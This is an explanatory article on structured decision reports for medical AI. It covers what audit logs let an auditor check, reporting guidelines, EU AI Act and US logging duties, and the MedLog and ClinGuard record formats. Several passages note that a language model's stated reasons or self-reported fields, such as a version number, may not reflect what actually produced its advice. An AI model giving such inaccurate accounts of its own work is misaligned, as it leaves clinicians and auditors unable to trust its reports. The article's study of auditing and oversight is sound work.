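# Structured decision reports for medical AI: what they let an auditor check and what they cannot prove

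## What a decision report is and what an auditor needs from it

A structured decision report is a machine-readable record of one output of a medical AI system. It contains the system's input, the model version, the advice produced, the stated reasons for that advice and what the clinician did next. The report follows a schema, a formal list of fields with the type and permitted values of each, so that a program can read thousands of reports consistently. Most of these systems are clinical decision support software, which gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. An audit is an examination of what such a system did, against a method or standard chosen beforehand. The auditor may work for a hospital's patient-safety office, a regulator or an outside reviewer.

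Decision support goes back to the 1960s and 1970s, when early programs helped doctors choose antibiotics and manage acid-base disorders. According to Labkoff, Oladimeji and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a responsible future*, people could follow the algorithms in these programs but could rarely see the data behind them. A language model, by contrast, has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, so a clinician can ask it almost anything and get prose back. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, report that at least 377 US health systems and providers had piloted or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025. They found no broadly adopted standard for recording each use. They propose one called MedLog, which writes a record for every call to a model, and they tried it in four clinical deployments.

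### One paragraph of advice

In an invented case, a 71-year-old patient on a general ward has a temperature of 38.6 °C and a blood pressure of 94/58 mmHg. The latest lactate, a blood measurement that tends to rise when the circulation is failing, is 2.8 mmol/L, but the sample is nine hours old. An AI system that runs on a language model reads the chart and returns one fluent paragraph that mentions the fever, describes the lactate as mildly raised and calls the patient low risk.

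The model produced that paragraph one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it uses all the text so far (the instructions, the chart extracts and its own output up to that point) to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The software often picks with some randomness, so the same chart can yield a different paragraph on a second attempt. The procedure is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of how health professionals use these tools, describes their output as "fluent whether or not it is correct", so an auditor cannot judge the paragraph's accuracy by how well it reads.

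Here is what the auditor cannot learn from it:

- which lactate value the model used, and how old that value was
- which version of the model ran, with what instructions and settings
- what else the software retrieved from the chart, and what it left behind
- who saw the advice, and when
- what they did about it

The age of the lactate result may affect a model's risk score. In the intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to record every prediction of BEACON, an early-warning model for circulatory and respiratory failure. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, BEACON's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last lactate test grew from under 2 hours to over 22. They think the model partly treats a recent test as a sign that somebody is worried, so it rates patients who haven't been tested lately as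 safer. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect because it left out the time points where lactate or blood pressure was missing. BEACON is not a language model, and the ward system might not share the fault, but an auditor can't check for it without knowing how old the lactate result was.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a health system's note-drafting assistant comes under suspicion after a run of delayed follow-ups. The safety team wants to know which version was active, what prompt templates it used and how often clinicians accepted its text with minimal edits. According to the paper, in many current deployments these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration settings, experiment trackers and email threads.

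Labkoff and colleagues list what to document for each use: the question, the response, whether a clinician reviewed and agreed with it, the date and time, and any references needed to clarify how the system was used. This record would answer many of an auditor's questions about the ward patient, but it might not show which model version ran or how old the lactate measurement was, because the list includes neither the version nor the input data.

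### Records that hospitals already have

A log is a list of events that software writes as they happen. Every hospital with electronic records keeps an access log, which *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022) describes as capturing who viewed which patient record, what they did and when. Access logs exist in this form because US law, in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, requires organisations that hold electronic health information to "record and examine activity" in the systems that contain it. The purpose was security. An access log can show that a doctor opened the 71-year-old's chart at a given minute, and lawyers use such entries in malpractice cases. But Noori and colleagues point out that these logs do not capture the use of AI models, so the auditor would see that the doctor opened the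 chart but would find no record of the model's advice.

A model card is a document that describes a model's design, intended use, test results and known limitations. Developers write it for a release, before anyone uses the model on patients. The card for the ward system would be the same for this patient as for every other, whether or not the doctor followed the advice.

Even a good published study has a similar limit. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Decision2Care, a system that chooses among listed options instead of writing text, on 546 emergency admissions. Its diagnoses were right 86.5% of the time on average, ranging from 42.9% for bleeding around the brain to 100% for meningitis. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs those figures, but no one can use them to determine whether the system was wrong about a given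 patient.

### Four questions

An auditor who opens the file on the ward patient may want to know what happened, whether the model's output can be reproduced, whether it was right, or why the model produced it. People tend to conflate these four questions under the word "auditable", but they need quite different evidence.

An auditor who wants to know what happened needs the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from and how they were processed. In *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*, Curcin (2016) says users should be able to look up any action and find the data sets, exact software versions and people involved. For the ward patient, that means the lactate of 2.8 with its sampling time, the model version, the output text, and the name of whoever read it.

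To check whether a decision can be reproduced, an auditor gives the same input to the same version of the system under the same settings and compares the new output with the stored one. Curcin calls this replicability and reserves "reproducibility" for confirming a result on new data, which is a much stronger claim. A second run that disagrees with the stored answer doesn't prove that somebody altered the record, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Noori and colleagues in San Diego logged a language model that read charts for a sepsis quality measure, and compared its answers when the software repeated a question about the same patient. Agreement averaged 95.4%, but only 88.4% when the question was whether the patient had severe sepsis.

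Both questions concern events inside computer systems, which software can record as they occur, and structure makes those records easier to search. Suppose the hospital wants to find every patient whom the system called low risk based on a lactate result more than six hours old. A short query can do this if the reports have fields for the value, the sampling time and the advice, but if they are written in paragraphs, somebody has to read them all, and most may not mention the sampling time.

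Counting is just as useful. Clinicians in Bern had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came within the first hour. The unit then stopped sending those early alarms to physicians. Comparing groups can also reveal problems that nobody had complained of and that would be hard to find by reading individual records. In New York, 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment were logged. For evening appointments, which made up 0.07% of these, the model predicted a no-show rate of 31.7%, but the actual rate was 58.5%.

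A program can also check fields against rules. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that inspects an AI agent's proposed actions, such as a referral to a nursing facility, before they are carried out. The study planted faults in the proposals, including invented policy identifiers and out-of-date patient information. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in records from a research database of real hospital stays. These results show that a program can do this sort of checking once the fields exist, but they are weak evidence of how well it would catch errors that arise naturally, because the study derived the faults from the same rules that the checks enforce.

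*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* searched regulators' adverse event databases for AI devices and found no AI-specific codes and reports that varied widely in detail. Automated text analysis was not accurate enough for the study's needs. Having fields is not enough, though. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database, and found that some columns were entirely empty and that entries in others were often inaccurate, vague or misleading. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, sets a more demanding test. It counts a record as useful only if a program can mechanically answer the common audit questions from it, which may be impossible even when a system logs every prompt.

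The record the software makes when it gives advice cannot show whether the advice was right. It would be the same whether the ward patient went home well two days later or was in intensive care by morning. Somebody can add the outcome afterwards, as MedLog allows, but that information comes from the patient's later course, not from anything the AI system recorded about itself.

The outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was sound, because an acceptable final diagnosis can conceal unsafe steps on the way. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) therefore sets out an audit that judges each decision against both the documented final diagnosis and the evidence available when the system made it. The ward patient shows why an auditor also needs a standard. BEACON's developers define circulatory failure as a lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or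 less or drugs to support the circulation. The patient meets the lactate condition, but on a blood sample that is nine hours old, and narrowly misses the pressure condition, since a reading of 94/58 gives a mean of about 70 by the usual estimate. Clinicians have to argue out whether "low risk" was defensible, and a decision report can only show them what information the system had.

A model will usually give a reason for its answer. Bao and colleagues note that a transcript shows what a language-model agent did, but that the explanation in it may omit the findings that led to a particular decision. To find out which findings affected the decision, an auditor has to change the input and run the model again. Bao and colleagues removed two pancreatic enzyme results from Decision2Care's input and repeated the diagnosis, and accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points.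 Removing the imaging reports made no difference. If the ward system writes that the patient is low risk because the lactate is only mildly raised, an auditor can test that reason by changing the lactate value and checking whether the answer changes.

### Who wrote each field

The fields of a decision report come from three sources. Software around the model writes system-recorded fields from what it observed, such as the time of the call, the model version or the lactate value it retrieved. The model generates the content of model-stated fields, such as a reason or a confidence figure. A clinician fills in human-entered fields, such as acceptance, override or the reason for an override.

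Entries from different sources can look alike in a report. A report on the ward patient might list a sampling time nine hours before the call, the model's remark that "recent lactate is only mildly raised", and the word "accepted", all in the same format. The schema guarantees the format of each entry, not its truth. If a designer lets the model fill in the version field, the model will generate a plausible version number by predicting likely tokens, as it does for all its output. A confidence figure can also come from either the model's text or the software's records. A model might write "90% confident", whereas Decision2Care's software stores the probability that the model returned for every option.

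Keeping the fields' origins separate lets an auditor check one field against another. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) uses this approach to check an AI companion's claims about itself against logs and source code, marking each claim supported, contradicted or unresolved. In the ward example, if the hospital has a rule about how old a "recent" lactate may be, the sampling time contradicts the word "recent". The claim that the lactate drove the answer remains unresolved.

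System-recorded fields deserve more trust than model-stated ones, but not complete trust. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the strongest adversary it would survive. An agent's own narrative survives none, while a log under the provider's control survives a misbehaving agent but not a provider who wants to change it. They also distinguish the integrity of a record from its coverage. In measurements they cite, 74 web addresses returned exactly as many bytes as the reading software would accept, which suggests that the software had cut the pages off. Its record of what it read could be genuine and still cover only the first part of a page. A hospital system that stores only the start of a long chart extract would have the same defect, and a signature on the file would not reveal it.

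Human-entered fields have weaknesses too, and one is that people often leave them blank. In Ho Chi Minh City, where Noori and colleagues logged a model that monitored patients for worsening tetanus, 1,105 of 3,406 records carried a clinician's annotation. The interface also marked an alert as "handled" if anyone interacted with it and "ignored" if not. The system generates that mark from clicks, so it doesn't record a clinician's judgement as an annotation does. "Accepted" on the ward patient's report could be either kind of field. It shows that somebody using the doctor's account pressed a button, but not whether the doctor noticed that the lactate was nine hours old.

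## What reporting guidelines and laws require

A hospital that wants decision reports will probably start from what its staff and suppliers already have to write down. Researchers who publish studies of medical AI follow reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should contain. Companies that sell these systems and hospitals that use them have legal duties, and accreditation bodies sometimes add advice. Many of these texts call for information that belongs in a decision report, such as the model version. But most of them concern a study or a product, so an auditor may find that no one kept a record of the system's advice on a particular patient, even though everyone followed the rules.

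### Guidelines for published studies

TRIPOD is a 2015 checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. A 2024 revision, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning and has 27 items. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended it again because existing guidelines did not deal with prompting, variation between a model's answers or the grading of free text. The extended list has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and the model's task, such as summarising notes or answering questions.

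Under TRIPOD-LLM, authors should report the model's name, its version and the last date of its training. They should also describe the prompts and settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. If the model is closed-source, outsiders cannot keep a copy, so authors should also give the date they ran it. If the supplier later changes the model without renaming it, that date may be the only clue to what the researchers tested. Authors should report both the raw output and the result after any processing by software. Those who evaluate an existing model should also describe the intended user, the degree of human oversight, how to handle poor or unavailable input data, and whether users need expertise to handle the input.

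The item on poor or unavailable input applies to the 71-year-old whose lactate result was nine hours old. A paper that complies might state that the system reuses the last lactate result for up to 24 hours. A reader would then know that the system routinely accepts nine-hour-old results, but not how old this patient's result was.

Gallifant and colleagues' checklist marks each item with the study designs it applies to. The item on prompts and settings is marked for building a model, research on methods and evaluating an existing model, but not for evaluating a model within a clinical workflow, where a hospital might need it most. A study can fit more than one design, so hospital researchers may well report the settings anyway, and a separate item on how researchers designed their prompts applies to every study. Still, researchers who read the marks narrowly could publish a study of the ward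 system without reporting its temperature setting.

Other reporting guidelines cover specific kinds of study. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials that test an AI system as the treatment, and SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the protocols written before those trials begin. Trial authors must report which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained the input data, how they handled poor or missing input, what the system produced and how its output contributed to decisions. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a system's answers with a trusted reference diagnosis. Its additions mainly concern data handling, the AI test itself and bias between groups. CHART (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Authors must identify the model and its version, and describe the prompts and how they asked it questions. Researchers often write these questions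 themselves, so a study may involve no patients.

DECIDE-AI (2022) probably comes closest to what an auditor wants. It is for small, early studies of decision support in live clinical use, where researchers need to know how people used the system as well as how accurate it was. They report how far clinicians agreed with the advice, and describe when and why clinicians departed from it. To do this, they have to collect something like the human-entered fields of a decision report for each patient. But the published paper gives mostly totals, and the hospital is free to stop collecting the fields when the study ends.

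Trial reports seem to follow the CONSORT-AI guideline fairly well overall. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale et al., 2024) reviewed 65 trials and found median compliance of 90% with the guideline's items, although only 10 trials mentioned using it. The reports often left out the algorithm version, which is the item an auditor would look for first.

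A study can satisfy every item on the TRIPOD-LLM checklist without showing an auditor what happened with the ward patient. Suppose the system's developers publish such a study of 4,000 admissions, including the 71-year-old's. Their paper gives two version numbers, because the supplier updated the model halfway through, and prints the prompts in an appendix. An auditor can't tell from the paper which version ran on that patient, what paragraph the doctor read or whether the doctor acted on it. The research team may have those details in a database, but the checklist only requires authors to describe the data's availability, and a sentence saying the data are confidential would seem to be enough. The database also won't include a patient who arrives a year after the study closes.

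These papers would be hard for a program to compare in any case. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guidelines specify what researchers should report but not how to encode it. Two papers can both describe how they divided their data between training and testing, yet in ways that software cannot compare. The TRIPOD-LLM website helps authors complete the checklist and then produces a PDF.

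Imanov and colleagues propose a bundle of machine-readable files to accompany each model, with minimum fields for eight kinds of event, from the extraction of clinical notes to the model's release. They tried it on a model and 498,000 synthetic notes. A program could use such a bundle to find out which data set the developers trained a model on and which version of the data they tested it on. But none of the eight events is a clinician using the model on a patient, so the bundle would be no more help than a paper in finding out what happened on the ward.

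### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main record-keeping duties only to high-risk systems. A medical AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale. A system can also be high-risk under Annex III because of its use, and the health care uses listed there include deciding who is eligible for public health services, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients.

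Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI component of a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble repeats this condition and explains that a component does not perform a safety function if its provider intends it only for things like user assistance or service efficiency. *AI Act Compliance Within the MyHealth@EU Framework* (Simjanoska Misheva, Shahpaski and colleagues, 2025) is therefore too broad in describing AI-based clinical decision support as automatically high-risk. A tool that tidies a doctor's notes might not be high-risk, but the ward system very probably would be, because it rates how much danger a patient is in.

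The logging duty itself is short. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12*, the European Commission's online copy of the text, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy, gives the three purposes that the logs have to serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
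- helping the provider, the company responsible for the system, to monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer, here the hospital, to monitor how it operates

Article 12 does not list the fields a medical system must log. Its only list, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. That list covers the start and end times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. With the patient's chart in place of the database, it would be a decent start for a decision report.

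How much the ward system has to log therefore depends on how one reads the purposes. The Bern records support logging the age of each input. BEACON's risk scores fell as lactate results got older, and nobody could have found that pattern in a list of call times. If logs have to help people identify situations in which a system may present a risk, and old inputs create such situations, then the logs should include the age of each input. A provider could dispute this argument because it relies on the article's purpose, and could record only the time of each call and any error messages as the relevant events. Technical standards might settle the matter, but their late arrival is one of the reasons the European Union gave for postponing the duties.

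The Act also does not prescribe a file format for logs. The closest provision is Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, which lets authorities that protect fundamental rights demand documentation "in accessible language and machine-readable format". This governs how an authority receives existing documents, so a provider could comply without having recorded anything about the ward patient. For monitoring after sale, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a common template and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

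### How long anyone has to keep the logs

*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate for at least six months, and *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) places a matching duty on the hospital. Both articles also require the period to suit the system's intended purpose, so a hospital might need to keep logs for longer. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

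If the ward patient's family complains seven months after the admission, and no other law sets a longer period, the hospital may argue that it was entitled to delete the log a month earlier. The family could reply that six months is too short for a system that advises on acute illness, since complaints and lawsuits often begin later than that. A hospital would do better to decide how long to keep the logs when it buys the system, and the obvious choice would be to keep them as long as the medical record.

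Each duty also covers only logs under the organisation's control. If the ward system runs on the provider's servers, the hospital may hold only the final paragraph. The provider may send the chart extract to another company that runs the language model, and neither the hospital nor the provider may be able to get that company's logs. A contract can solve this by requiring each company to hand over what it records.

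Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. But the article does not require doctors to record whether they read, accepted or rejected the system's advice. The duty to keep logs covers only those the system generates automatically, so each hospital decides how to handle the fields of a decision report that people fill in.

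The rules for documents about the product are much stricter. Annex IV of the Act requires a technical file covering the system's version, intended use, architecture, data sources, test results and human oversight. Simjanoska Misheva and colleagues say this file must be kept for at least ten years. Eight years after the admission, an auditor could still read how the designers meant the system to treat old lactate results, but the log of how it treated this one might have been deleted more than seven years earlier.

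The safety standards of England's National Health Service, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, have a similar emphasis. They require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation controls it, and a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hazard log doesn't record events as they happen, so it might contain the line "system may rely on outdated blood results" without anybody knowing how often that has occurred. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) adds that the standards assume software that always gives the same output for the same input, and don't define what evidence of transparency an AI system should supply. The paper suggests adding explanations of individual cases to the safety case. These would be examples that support an argument about the product,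 so most patients would still have no entry in it.

Simjanoska Misheva and colleagues make one of the few proposals to attach AI information to a particular patient's record. They would add fields to the patient summaries sent between EU countries, showing whether AI contributed, its rationale, its risk class and a link to the technical file. They tested the idea with a simulated transmission. The rationale would usually be text generated by the model, so a doctor in the receiving country could read it but couldn't tell whether the advice was actually based on it.

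### The right to an explanation

The AI Act will give some patients a right to an explanation, but probably not the ward patient. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

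Medical devices become high-risk under the AI Act through Annex I. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, does not mention that annex, so it covers a device only if the device's use also appears in Annex III. An AI tool that ranks patients as they arrive at an emergency department would seem to qualify as emergency triage. The same software rating a patient who was admitted to a general ward two days ago would seem not to, although where triage ends is open to argument. The hospital's duty under Article 26 to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them has the same limit, so the ward patient may have no right under the Act to be told about the software or to receive an explanation.

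Where the Article 86 right to an explanation applies, the hospital has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It could do so from a record of what the system advised, when the doctor saw the advice and what the doctor decided. It would not have to show why the model gave that advice. Article 86 also does not require the hospital to keep such a record, so staff without one would have to reconstruct the decision from the chart and memory.

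The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean mainly the General Data Protection Regulation, whose Articles 15 and 22 give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Those provisions would not normally cover a case in which a doctor reads the paragraph, examines the patient and then decides. The patient can still ask for the medical record, but it won't contain the advice if the hospital never stored it there.

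### When the European duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Most medical AI falls under Annex I, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, a commentary for life sciences companies, describes the extra time as welcome for makers of AI-enabled devices. An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device could qualify under both annexes. The amended text has no special rule for that case, so a cautious provider would work to the earlier date.

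Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. On paper, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can enforce the right before then.

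Under the European Union's amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A provider that replaces the language model inside its product every few months could lose the exemption quickly, but someone would have to show that the replacement was a significant change and when it happened. If the system recorded its version on every report, an auditor could at least establish the date.

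The Commission could also narrow the logging duty before it takes effect. A new paragraph of Article 2 requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit particular duties for Annex I systems because product law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's duties to build in logging and to keep the logs. Article 26 is not included, so a hospital could still have to keep any logs a device generated, even if the Act no longer required the device to generate them.

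Reform of medical device law may bring a larger change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the two medical device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B, and lawmakers are supposed to write equivalent requirements into the law for that sector. The Omnibus made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. If Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal, Articles 12, 19 and 26 would stop applying directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. What its logs must contain would then depend on the device regulations.

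### The United States

American law has no general counterpart to Article 12. Several rules touch on parts of a decision report, and each has a different purpose.

Under a 2016 statute, decision support software is not a medical device, and so falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's device rules, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must display or analyse medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to health professionals. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The agency reissued its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. In the 2022 edition, the agency recommended that developers describe the software's inputs and logic in plain language and alert users to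 missing or unexpected input values.

The ward system would have a better claim to meet the last condition if it displayed "lactate 2.8, taken nine hours ago" beside its advice, because the doctor could then judge the number independently. If it displayed only "lactate mildly raised", the doctor would have to open the chart to find out how old the result was. However, the software only has to make this review possible. It can pass even if no doctor looks at the basis for its advice, and the developer does not have to store what was on the screen. Software that passes is also exempt from the device rules, including the duty on manufacturers to report serious malfunctions. A product that is easier for a doctor to check may therefore leave a regulator less to examine.

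The condition is harder to apply to language models because the reason shown on the screen may not be what produced the advice. In that case, a doctor can review the argument for a recommendation without learning anything about its basis.

HTI-1, a federal rule the health department issued in 2023, sets separate duties for makers of electronic health records. According to *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026), certified products must give clinicians information about an algorithm's input features, intended scope, performance and fairness, along with a schedule for continued monitoring. These items, known in the rule as source attributes, describe the model in general, as a model card does.

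Alu and colleagues propose a record that also contains an audit trail for each decision. They present all of this as exactly the information that such rules require, but their own summary of HTI-1 includes nothing about individual decisions. The audit trail would still be useful, because a hospital cannot learn from a vendor's pre-release fairness figure whether the model is biased in its treatment of the hospital's own patients. In a simulation of 1,000 patients, Alu and colleagues added a gender bias to the data and then looked for it in the logs of two models. They found a statistically significant bias in one model's logs (p = 0.008) but not in the other's (p = 0.57).

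One provision of HTI-1 resembles a decision report. Certified software must let users give feedback on decision support that follows explicit clinical rules, and it must be able to export that feedback in a computable format, along with the intervention, action taken, user, date and location. A hospital could use this export to find out how often doctors dismissed a drug-allergy warning. But the provision does not cover predictive models, whose advice is usually harder to check. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements, so a hospital that relies on them would need to check whether the proposal has become final.

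HIPAA, the health privacy law behind hospital access logs, applies more widely. Its audit-control rule covers any system that contains or uses electronic health information, which clearly includes an AI system that reads charts. The rule does not list the fields a log must contain. An entry showing that the ward software opened the chart at 14:02 under its own account would probably satisfy an inspector, regardless of the advice the software gave at 14:03. HIPAA also requires organisations to keep certain security documentation for six years, but that provision does not mention audit logs by name.

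In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to set up governance for AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, protect data, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially, assess risk and bias, and train staff. A hospital could hardly monitor quality or investigate a safety event without some record of what its AI systems advised, but the guidance does not prescribe a schema for that record.

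Vendors have begun to offer their own formats. *OMP Domain Profile* (Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola, 2026), written for the company Veridom, specifies a record of each clinical AI decision that includes the reviewer's professional number, type of licence, time of review and verdict (approved, modified, overridden or escalated to a specialist). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no official standing and lapses after six months, in this case on 7 October 2026. The format requires reviewers to give an independent reason when they modify or override the advice, but not when they approve it. The doctor who accepted "low risk" for the ward patient could therefore leave the reason blank, although an auditor would particularly want to know what the doctor had checked.

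### The instruments compared

In the table, "single decision" means that the instrument concerns what happened to one identifiable patient.

| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Unit covered | What people must record or provide | Machine-readable format prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Voluntary, though journals may require it | Study | Prediction model, data, methods and performance | No |
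| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Voluntary, though journals may require it | Study | Model version, prompts, settings, date of use for closed models, input handling, human oversight | No |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI (2020) | Voluntary, though journals may require them | Study | Algorithm version, input handling, output and its part in decisions | No |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Voluntary, though journals may require it | Study | How clinicians used the system, and where they departed from its advice | No |
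| STARD-AI (2025) | Voluntary, though journals may require it | Study | AI test, data handling, accuracy and bias | No |
| CHART (2025) | Voluntary, though journals may require it | Study | Chatbot version, prompts and method of questioning | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) | Product, through events during its use | Automatic logs, with no list of fields for medical systems | No |
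| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Binding from the same dates | Product, through events during its use | Logs under the organisation's control, for at least six months | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Binding, but of uncertain effect before December 2027 | Single decision, for Annex III uses only | An explanation on request, with no duty to keep a record | No |
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Binding in the English NHS | Product | Hazard log and safety case | No |
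| US decision support test and FDA guidance (2026) | Test binding, guidance voluntary | Product | A basis for each recommendation that a clinician can review | No |
| US HTI-1 source attributes | Binding on certified products, with removal proposed | Product | Inputs, scope, performance and fairness of the model | No |
| US HTI-1 feedback export | Binding on certified products | Single decision, for rule-based support only | Intervention, action taken, user, date and location | Yes, a "computable format" of the maker's choice |
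| HIPAA audit controls | Binding | Information system | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information | No |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | Voluntary | Organisation | Governance, monitoring and safety events | No |

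## Choosing the fields of the report

None of these laws and guidelines lists the fields for a system like the one on the ward, so the hospital has to choose its own. It can start from MedLog, the protocol that Noori and colleagues proposed, and borrow from newer proposals and older data standards where MedLog lacks detail.

### The nine fields of MedLog

A MedLog record has nine fields, most of which contain several smaller ones.

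| Field | What it holds | Can it be empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record identifier, server, time of the call, time the software retrieved the inputs, protocol version, optional links to other calls in the same task | No |
| Model | Model and version, links to its model card and to a description of its training data, any changes made at the time of use | No |
| User | The software process that made the call and, where possible, the person behind it | The person can be missing |
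| Target | The patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output | Yes, if the output has no particular subject |
| Inputs | Prompts, instructions and data, or identifiers for finding data that are too large to store | Only in a minimal record |
| Artifacts | Retrieved documents, reasoning text, confidence estimates, an agent's memory | Yes |
| Outputs | What the user was meant to see, such as a score, text, explanation or recommendation | Only if the run failed |
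| Outcomes | Later treatment and results, with a note of how strong the link to the advice is | Yes |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | Yes |

For clinics with little infrastructure, Noori and colleagues accept a minimal record with only the header, the model and the outputs. For the ward patient, this record would show which model version gave the advice "low risk", but it would not include the lactate value, so nobody could learn from it that the value was old.

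The software builds a full record in stages. When a call begins, it sends the header, model, user, target and inputs to a collector, a server that stores log messages. This first message creates an identifier for the record. Later messages use the same identifier to add the artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as they become available, though outcomes may arrive weeks later. If the model's server crashes before it produces any output, the record still exists, with a patient and a lactate result but no advice. An auditor can then tell a failed run from a patient whom the system never assessed.

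An unfinished record can also mean that a later message got lost, or that the model is still working. Oke (2026), in *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, proposes specifying which events each use of a model should produce and comparing them with the events the software logged. The proposal is theoretical and Oke reports no test of it, but a hospital could adopt a simple version, such as counting any call with no output after five minutes as failed.

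MedLog groups its fields by subject and doesn't separate data that software recorded from claims that a model generated. For example, the artifacts field can hold both documents that the software retrieved and reasoning that the model wrote. A hospital that adopts MedLog should therefore label the origin of each entry.

The user field also needs an addition, because it identifies the person or software that made the call, which may not be the person who read the result. Noori and colleagues concede that calls are harder to attribute to one clinician on a ward, where people work in teams, than in an outpatient clinic. If a scheduled job runs the ward system every hour, the user is a piece of software, so the report needs a separate field for the doctor who reads the paragraph.

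The protocol is still at an early stage. The *MedLog API Specification* from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group that helped develop the protocol, is at version 0.0.1, and its "metadata" field is called "header" in the paper. A program that looks for one name will miss the other, which is a good reason to store the schema's version in every report.

### What ClinGuard adds

ClinGuard, the software with which Wu and colleagues check an AI agent's proposed actions, produces a record of whether an action may go ahead. In their worked example, an agent wants to send a patient's referral papers to a nursing facility, but a screening form that the hospital's rules require is missing. The record of this attempt includes:

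- a hash of the context, which is a short string that software calculates from the retrieved data and their timestamps, and which comes out differently if anybody changes them
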